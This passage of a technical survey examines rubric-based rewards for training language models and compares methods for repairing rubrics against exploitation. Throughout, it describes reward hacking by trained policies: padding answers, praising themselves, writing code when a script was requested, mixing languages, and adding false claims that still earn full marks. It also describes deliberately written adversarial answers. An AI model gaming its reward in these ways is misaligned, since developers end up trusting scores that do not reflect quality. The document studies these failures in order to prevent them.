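The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two universal criteria, because the all-or-nothing reward also gives a response nothing if it fails any other criterion. The test favours this reward, since it too counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. That standard may be right for an instruction with six firm requirements, but on the bicarbonate question it would give no reward to a response with the correct dose that left out the patient's pH.

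A developer can instead reserve the strict treatment for a few serious faults. Yu and colleagues, for instance, count repetitive text and language inconsistency as critical violations when they combine the scores for individual criteria.

### Training with and without universal criteria

Li and colleagues also ran the most direct test of general criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version with GRPO on 9,000 user prompts, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses against a checklist written for each prompt. In one condition, they added two general criteria against exploitation to every checklist, as the earlier checklist paper did. All criteria in a checklist had equal weight.

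| Benchmark (%) | Base model, per-prompt only | Base model, with universal criteria | Instruct model, per-prompt only | Instruct model, with universal criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| InFoBench | 81.2 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| FollowBench, every constraint met | 62.8 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| FollowBench, individual constraints met | 71.0 | 74.2 | 84.1 | 83.9 |

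The universal criteria improved seven of the eight results, mostly by a point or two. On FollowBench, they raised the base model's score from 55.6% to 60.3% for constraints on format and from 66.2% to 69.7% for requests set in a particular situation. The score for constraints on content stayed at 38.4%. This makes sense, because a criterion that applies to every prompt can't specify the content a particular answer needs.

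The final scores show that universal criteria can help. To test whether they also delay exploitation, the researchers tracked the base model over 300 updates. At intervals, Gemini 3 Pro compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with answers that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the checklists. When the policy was trained only on per-prompt checklists, its win rate peaked around update 100 and then declined. With universal criteria, the win rate was steadier and began to fall only after about update 220.

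The researchers conclude that fixed criteria against exploits help only temporarily. The curves fit this interpretation, but the evidence is thin. The researchers report repeat runs only for their own method, so chance could explain some of the difference between the two policies. With 300 prompts, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a small late decline is hard to interpret. The win rate could also have fallen because the policy was exploiting the two universal criteria, had found a new exploit that they didn't cover, or was getting worse for some other reason.

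The test also used the weaker form of the mixed design, in which a response could violate a universal criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting one more checklist item. The researchers used vetoes for the prompt-specific criteria they added during training, but not for the two universal criteria. Testing the universal criteria as vetoes would show whether the late decline came from the criteria themselves or from how the reward combined them.

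The research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues used something closer to a veto. A plan lost credit for a goal-specific criterion if it violated any of the general guidelines. Even so, scores from the training judge and the outside judge eventually diverged on whether the larger policy was still improving. The experiment did not track a run without the guidelines, so they may have delayed the divergence.

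### Would universal criteria have helped the medical policy?

In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, correctness and conciseness fell as the rubric reward rose. The general rubric from Gunjal and colleagues has criteria for both. Adding those criteria to every medical rubric is an obvious remedy, but neither group tested it.

Adding two general criteria as ordinary weighted items probably wouldn't prevent exploitation. If they were added to a 26-item rubric at the average weight, they would make up about 7% of the total weight. The share for presence-based criteria would drop from 90% to about 84%, so the policy would still earn most of its reward by including more material.

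Giving the general criteria a larger weight or a veto would help only if the judge could recognise the faults, including the danger in the calcium advice. With general criteria, the judge therefore regains some of the discretion that per-prompt rubrics were meant to remove.

What counts as "excessive" information is also a matter of judgement. A worried parent may need one clear instruction, while a doctor may want the calculation and the reasons for a smaller dose. If a universal criterion against excess can veto a response, a strict judge could teach the policy to leave out warnings the doctor needs, while a lenient judge would let most padding through.

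Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate, where the policy adapts too closely to one guess at what matters for a prompt. Universal criteria improve that guess by adding a few things that nearly always matter, but they don't supply the prompt-specific criteria that the rubric is missing.

In one exploit catalogued by Li and colleagues, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the checklist required only that the output be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. That code would pass both criteria that He and colleagues added if it was complete and contained no self-evaluation. A general criterion about addressing the request might catch the exploit, but only if the judge noticed which kind of script the user meant. A prompt-specific criterion that mentions a sports announcement would remove most of that uncertainty.

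Other exploits in the catalogue, such as unfilled placeholders, repeated paragraphs, and comments praising the response, are easier to rule out for every prompt. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt with a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols. A developer who has seen this once can add a criterion against unrequested language changes to every rubric, with an exception for translation and other multilingual tasks.

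Developers usually learn which faults to name by reading a policy's outputs, but some exploits recur, so general criteria can still help new projects. Self-praise appeared in both *SALMON* and *AdvancedIF*, and the developers of Kimi K2 wrote a rule against responses that explain why they are good. Of the exploits that emerged in Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiment, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. A short early run could easily miss it, so a criterion against it is worth including from the start.

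## Can rubrics be repaired before or during training?

A universal criterion is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply the dose, diagnosis or warning missing from a particular prompt's rubric. Several groups have therefore tried to repair the per-prompt criteria. Some look for exploitable weak spots before training. Others write new criteria in response to what the policy produces, or change which criteria count from one update to the next.

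### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes about the best responses matter far more than its mistakes about poor ones. They start from a known result. If training maximises a reward *r* but penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

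where *π<sub>0</sub>* is the original model and *β* is the strength of the penalty. A smaller *β* lets training push harder. To isolate errors in ranking, they assume that the true reward and the proxy reward are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true reward after training is then

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,p(u)\,du,\qquad p(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where *t(u)* is the true reward of a response whose proxy reward is *u*, and *p(u)* is the weight that the trained policy gives to such responses. The exponential gives most of the weight to high values of *u*. With *β* = 0.1, the tenth of responses with the highest proxy rewards gets 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

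The table shows this formula's results for four proxies. Each figure is the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the original model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Error in the proxy | Light training, *β* = 0.3 (%) | Heavy training, *β* = 0.1 (%) | Limit as *β* nears 0 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 | 90 | 100 |
| Ranks the worst half backwards | 72 | 90 | 100 |
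| Ranks the best half backwards | 63 | 60 | 50 |
| Ranks the worst tenth above everything else | 54 | 37 | 10 |

A proxy reward that ranks the worst half of responses backwards does almost no harm. If it ranks the best half backwards, the policy improves at first and then loses its gains, as is usual in reward hacking.

Zhang and colleagues study errors like those in the second and third rows. The last row follows from the same formula and is closer to the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where padded responses with more false claims earned high rewards. The exponential weight depends on the proxy's ranking, so a bad response does the most damage when the proxy ranks it at the top. A rubric therefore has to separate excellent answers from good ones, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, and keep bad answers from getting full marks.

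The paper's repair method revises rubrics to better distinguish between strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. Because the model in training rarely produces excellent responses, the researchers collect some from stronger models and score them with the rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or changes criteria to separate them, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

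The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set came from a wider range of strong models. These are the medical results:

| Rubrics in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B (%) | HealthBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7 | 30.0 |
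| Refined with one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined with four great and varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Better responses led to better rubrics, and more comparisons helped further. Part of the benefit probably comes from the information in the strong responses, as with the reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training the model only to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt gave a 25.8% win rate, higher than training with the unrefined rubrics.

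In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined on both measures. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined too, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, a deliberate choice so that different preferences between writer and judge couldn't explain the decline. As a result, the wins may not reflect what anyone else would prefer. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, although these also mostly reward including content.

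The refinements may not correct that imbalance. Only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. When a model compares two great answers, it mostly finds things that one includes and the other doesn't. Neither answer is likely to recommend mixing bicarbonate with calcium, so the comparison gives the model no reason to write a criterion against it.

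### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for bad answers that get full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model write such answers on purpose. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A round of attack and repair goes like this:

1. An attacker reads the question and the rubric, then writes an answer that names Paris as the capital but places it in Asia. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
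2. The training judge grades the answer on each criterion. The attack succeeds only if the answer passes all of them.
3. A quality judge, which sees the answer and the alleged fault but not the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and does serious harm.
4. A repair agent makes the smallest change that would catch this fault and similar ones. Here it adds the missing factual check.
5. The training judge grades the same answer with the new rubric. If the answer now fails a criterion, a reviewer checks that the change caught the fault without ruling out valid answers.

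The next attack targets the repaired rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. Every role uses Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite except the training judge, which is GPT-4.1-mini.

The Paris example also shows the limits of the method. A check on the city's location wouldn't stop a response from giving a wrong population. The repair agent could write a broader criterion against false statements about Paris, but it would work only if the judge could identify which statements are false. For the bicarbonate question, the attacker would have to come up with a response involving calcium, and the quality judge would have to recognise the danger. If the model used for both roles can't identify the reaction, the method won't fix the rubric.

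The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, counting how often the preferred response scored higher. They also removed parts of the attack:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11 |
| Attacker describes faults but writes no answer | 71.69 |
| Attacker writes a passing answer with no deliberate fault | 72.80 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 73.97 |
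| RubricArmor | 77.09 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. On Chat-Hard, the test of difficult chat pairs, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because imagined faults led to criteria that penalised valid answers. A written attack gives the quality judge something concrete to check. The extra accuracy doesn't come from longer rubrics, since the average rubric on JudgeBench, one of the three test suites, grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Accuracy there rose by 11.5 points when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose unrepaired rubrics were already much better.

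For the training test, the researchers wrote rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts and trained three small Qwen policies with GRPO. RubricArmor scored highest in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The two exceptions were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for the 7-billion-parameter policy, where the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics led by 0.35 and 0.06 points. RubricArmor led on these two benchmarks as well when their scores were adjusted for length or style.

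The paper calls this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, because longer and more heavily formatted responses are a common exploit. But the researchers report only final scores. They didn't compare the training reward with an outside judgement throughout training, so it's unclear from the results whether the repairs prevented hacking or just made the rubrics more informative.

### Checking that a new criterion helps

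A repair can also make a rubric worse. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect this by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks. Two models then had to pick the better version of each rubric, either by reading both versions or by comparing responses written to satisfy each one.

| Model and what it compared | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) | ResearchQA (%) |
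| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubric texts | 72 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responses | 84 | 91 | 73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rubric texts | 36 | 15 | 34 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, responses | 77 | 76 | 65 |

When the models read only the rubrics, they did worse than chance in five of the six tests. They seem to have mistaken the extra criterion for an improvement. A developer who asks a model to check repaired rubrics could therefore approve harmful changes.

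One method filters proposed criteria by comparing responses. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a model proposes that the response must check the options in at least two separate steps. The system writes a response that meets this criterion, then edits it to break the criterion while still meeting the others. This test alone is misleading, because deleting the two steps leaves a bare answer, which looks worse even though a good answer doesn't need two steps.

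The system therefore also writes the best answer it can while breaking the criterion from the start. For example, it might answer that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. It then edits this answer to meet the criterion, and rejects the criterion if the edit doesn't improve the answer.

Rubrics built this way reached 79.24% accuracy on the same nine sets of pairs, compared with 76.01% for *Chasing the Tail* and 71.07% for direct generation. A different model wrote the rubrics in this paper, so the figures aren't comparable with RubricArmor's. When the system compared rubric texts instead of responses, accuracy fell to 74.28%. In training, the method also came first in 13 of 15 combinations.

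The two papers share a lead author and use the same three policies, benchmarks and benchmark judge, so comparing their scores before rubric training gives a rough idea of the noise. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 15.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval in one paper and 16.7% in the other, a gap of 1.1 points. RubricArmor led *Chasing the Tail* by 1.5 points on the same test with that policy. The 15 combinations also come from only three policies, each measured in five ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be.

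### Writing new criteria during training

A developer who waits to see the policy's responses before repairing a rubric doesn't have to guess what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards a response for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks because nobody anticipated either remark when writing the rubric.

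At every update, one method samples eight responses to a prompt from the current policy and eight from a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, compares the two sets of responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge then grades the current policy's responses with the old and new criteria together before the policy is updated.

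The researchers justify this with a bound on the error in each update. If *g<sub>U</sub>* is the update that the true reward would produce and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the one that the rubric produces, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where the last term is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The argument assumes, however, that every new criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight. A mistaken criterion can push the update further from the right one.

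Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics of about ten criteria each. They compared their method with several alternatives:

| Criteria in training | Held-out rubrics (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Model-written | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
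| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written and universal | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written and new, from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written and new, compared with original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written and new, compared with previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, which the paper gives as "up to 8". Criteria drawn from pairs of responses also did better on most measures than criteria drawn from single responses, which suggests that a model finds faults more easily when it can compare two responses.

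Adjusting for length removes most of the overall improvement. The best policy's win rate rises from 30.0% to 55.0% without the adjustment, but only from 28.2% to 30.4% with it. The policy seems to have learned mainly to write longer responses, even though some of the new criteria discouraged this, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The fixed universal criteria, which Rezaei and colleagues took from the earlier checklist paper, lowered the unadjusted AlpacaEval score but raised the length-controlled one by 2.3 points, leaving them at most 0.1 points behind the new criteria from the previous-policy comparison. The new criteria have a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, at 1.9 and 2.7 points. Only the version of the method that uses the previous policy beats universal criteria on every benchmark, although Rezaei and colleagues say that their method does so without making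 this distinction. The version that uses the original model scores slightly lower than universal criteria on GSM8K, a test of school maths (80.0% against 80.1%).

Length also complicates the comparison between human-written and model-written rubrics. The human-written ones lead by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval, but trail by 0.2 after adjusting for length. They lead by 2.2 points on the held-out rubrics, which people also wrote. When another policy was trained on expert science and maths problems, it scored 36.2% on GPQA-Diamond with human-written rubrics and 36.6% with model-written ones. This fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that physicians' rubrics had no advantage in training. Adding new criteria to the human-written rubrics raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 38.1%, a gain of about four questions.

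The method depends on o3-mini interpreting each difference correctly. Suppose only one response to the bicarbonate question includes the advice about calcium. o3-mini can write a criterion against the advice if it identifies the danger, but it may write one that rewards the advice if it treats it as a practical tip missing from the other response. The instructions tell o3-mini to base new criteria on the responses and not on its own knowledge, which prevents invented requirements but does not prevent this mistake.

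The choice of control policy matters for habits that spread slowly. The policy from the previous step has nearly all the same habits as the current one, so comparing the two may not reveal padding that both have learned. Comparing against the original model makes such padding easier to see, but the original's responses are weaker, so many of the differences will be real improvements. In the experiment, the two choices did about equally well.

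*DR Tulu*, by Shao and colleagues, uses a related method. It keeps criteria written after a web search and adds evolving ones, which a model writes by comparing several of the policy's current responses. The evolving criteria can reward a useful fact that the policy found in its own searches or penalise a new exploit. To keep the list short, the system retains the new criteria on which the responses differ most. The criteria written after a web search had the best average score in the paper's comparison of fixed rubrics, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the evolving criteria add.

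### Training the rubric writer too

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that writes the rubrics. The policy and the rubric writer share one base model, each with its own small set of added weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for the same prompt. A judge grades every answer with every rubric. Each answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, so a single badly written rubric has less influence.

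The rubric writer earns a reward for four things:

- **Discrimination:** how widely the rubric's scores vary between answers.
- **Diversity:** how different the criteria are from one another.
- **Alignment:** how closely the rubric resembles one prepared in advance.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the policy's answers improve, according to the prepared rubric, when it revises them using the new one.

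The reward for discrimination is meant to keep the rubric useful as the policy improves. If every answer meets a criterion, it gives GRPO no training signal, so the rubric writer has to produce a harder one. But a wide spread of scores doesn't mean the rubric measures quality. Suppose all eight answers to the bicarbonate question give the right dose and four of them end with a summary. A criterion about the dose has a spread of zero, while one requiring a closing summary splits the answers evenly and earns the maximum reward.

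The prepared rubric is supposed to prevent this kind of drift. But it also discourages the writer from adding criteria that the prepared rubric lacks, such as one about calcium, because they wouldn't make the new rubric more similar to it. Ding and colleagues also tested a version with no prepared rubric, in which the policy's revisions count as improvements if they score higher under the new rubric. A criterion asking for a closing summary would do well there too, because a summary is easy to add.

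Ding and colleagues report that their method outperformed both fixed rubrics and other changing rubrics, and that even the version without a prepared rubric improved the policy. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so if the policy learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its scores on rubric-based benchmarks would rise.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* changes the reward without writing any new criteria. At each update, the training program leaves out a random share of the prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to the prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still grades the full rubric, so the method adds no judge calls.

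The aim is to make the reward less dependent on any single criterion. Let *u* be a response's lead over the average response to the same prompt, in criterion points. If the program hides each criterion with probability *f*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *δ<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the response's result on criterion *k* and the average result. Suppose one response leads by four points because of a single criterion, and another leads by four points because of four criteria worth one point each. With half of the criteria hidden, both keep an average lead of two points. But the lead that depends on one criterion vanishes in half of the updates, and the broader lead vanishes in only one out of 16. The researchers present this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

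By the same reasoning, dropout should do little to discourage padding. A response that earns points by mentioning everything leads on many criteria, so it still leads when some of them are dropped.

The experiments used RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger outside judge. Every 20 updates, both judges graded responses to separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

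The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Every figure except the peak is an average over updates 400 to 600. A criterion is overclaimed if the training judge passes it and the stronger judge rejects it.

| Domain | Share hidden | Stronger judge, peak (%) | Stronger judge, late (%) | Gap between judges (points) | Overclaimed (%) | Training reward (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
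| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout raised the late score by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. It lowered training reward by at most 0.4 points in medicine and slightly increased it in science. But hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

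Even with dropout, the stronger judge rejected a large share of what the training judge accepted, and the science scores fell 16 to 18 points from their peak by update 600. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a policy that scores 67.5%, ten points higher than the late dropout policies. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't afford a strong judge to decide when to stop.

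The medical gains may also be due to chance. The researchers trained nearly every policy once, but they trained the four-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout in two separate runs. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The main results use the higher score, a gain of 3.0 points, while the lower score would have shown no gain. The seven-point improvement in science is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single run.

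Dropout is less effective when criteria overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, one sentence about overcorrection can meet two criteria. If the program hides each criterion independently with a probability of 50%, that sentence gets no reward in only a quarter of updates. The paper's block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together, so the sentence would get no reward in half of updates.

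Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the stronger judge's score in all six combinations of domain and model size. But the 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs, in which block dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%.

Both judges used the benchmarks' own criteria, so both would have missed a false claim that no criterion covered. The experiment measures how well dropout limits the exploitation of judge errors, and perhaps of vague criteria, but it provides little evidence about coverage gaps. Dropout can't fill these gaps because it only hides existing criteria, and it widens them when it hides a criterion that penalizes errors.

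### Early or late?

Repair before training works best for faults that someone can predict. The attacker in RubricArmor can anticipate an error such as a wrong continent, but it can't predict what the policy will discover after hundreds of updates. It also looks only for answers that fail badly while passing every criterion, so it might never produce the less obvious kind of failure seen in the medical policies trained by Mahmoud and colleagues. Those policies wrote long, mostly correct answers that met more criteria than before, though not all of them, and contained a few more errors.

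Repair during training can find this pattern because the long answers are available to read. But the criteria then depend on another model's quick, unchecked judgement. *CARE* showed the risk when its judge had no good answer for comparison and the resulting vetoes lowered the policy's InFoBench score. *Rubrics on Trial* suggests that asking a model to review the new criteria wouldn't catch the mistakes.

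New criteria also make training harder to monitor. GRPO can handle a changing rubric because it compares only responses scored on the same criteria. But if the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the policy may have got worse or the rubric may have become stricter, and the developer needs a fixed outside test to tell which. Rezaei and colleagues' method also starts from the original rubric each time it returns to a prompt, so any fault it found earlier has to be found again. It adds about eight criteria per prompt on each pass, so three passes through 1,500 prompts produce about 36,000 criteria, each used once.

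The difference in computation is smaller than one might expect. Over three passes, Rezaei and colleagues' method needs 24 comparisons and 24 control responses per prompt, and the judge must read a rubric nearly twice as long. Seven rounds of RubricArmor could take 28 calls to its agents and about 60 gradings of single criteria, although more than half of the prompts need fewer rounds. But RubricArmor does this work only once, and developers can reuse the rubrics for other policies. EvoRubrics needs more grading per step. With eight answers and four rubrics, for example, the judge grades 32 combinations, and the policy writes 32 revised answers to test whether the rubrics are constructive.

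A developer could combine these methods by attacking the rubrics before training, hiding part of them at each update, and adding criteria when an outside judge's score starts to fall. The RubricArmor paper describes its method as complementary to repairs during training, but doesn't test the two together.

### Could a general rubric be repaired the same way?

None of these experiments repaired a general rubric, and some of the methods would transfer badly. Comparing two excellent medical answers produces criteria such as the need for urgent imaging, which would be useless for most other prompts. Dropout could remove only one criterion at a time from a four-criterion rubric if three must remain, so a phrase that makes the judge wrongly mark an answer as correct would still earn credit in three quarters of the updates.

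An attack on a general rubric would often expose a mistake by the judge rather than a gap in the rubric. The rubric used by Gunjal and colleagues already forbids misleading factual errors, so the answer that places Paris in Asia can pass only if the judge overlooks the error. Adding another sentence to the rubric might not help, since the judge has already failed to apply the one that covers this error. The developer would do better to use a stronger judge or give the judge a reference answer.

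Repair during training looks more promising. A model could compare the current policy's responses with the original model's across hundreds of prompts and look for habits that have become more common. If the share of responses containing self-praise has risen from 1% to 30%, one new criterion can penalize it in all of them, and a person can read that criterion before it takes effect. Constitutional AI made a similar repair by hand, rewording its principles to discourage harsh responses.

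The filter in *Rubrics on Trial* could also improve a general rubric if it tested each criterion on a sample of prompts instead of one. For example, a criterion against hedging might improve a translation but harm advice about a bicarbonate dose. Testing the criterion on both prompts would show the conflict before training applies it to every response.
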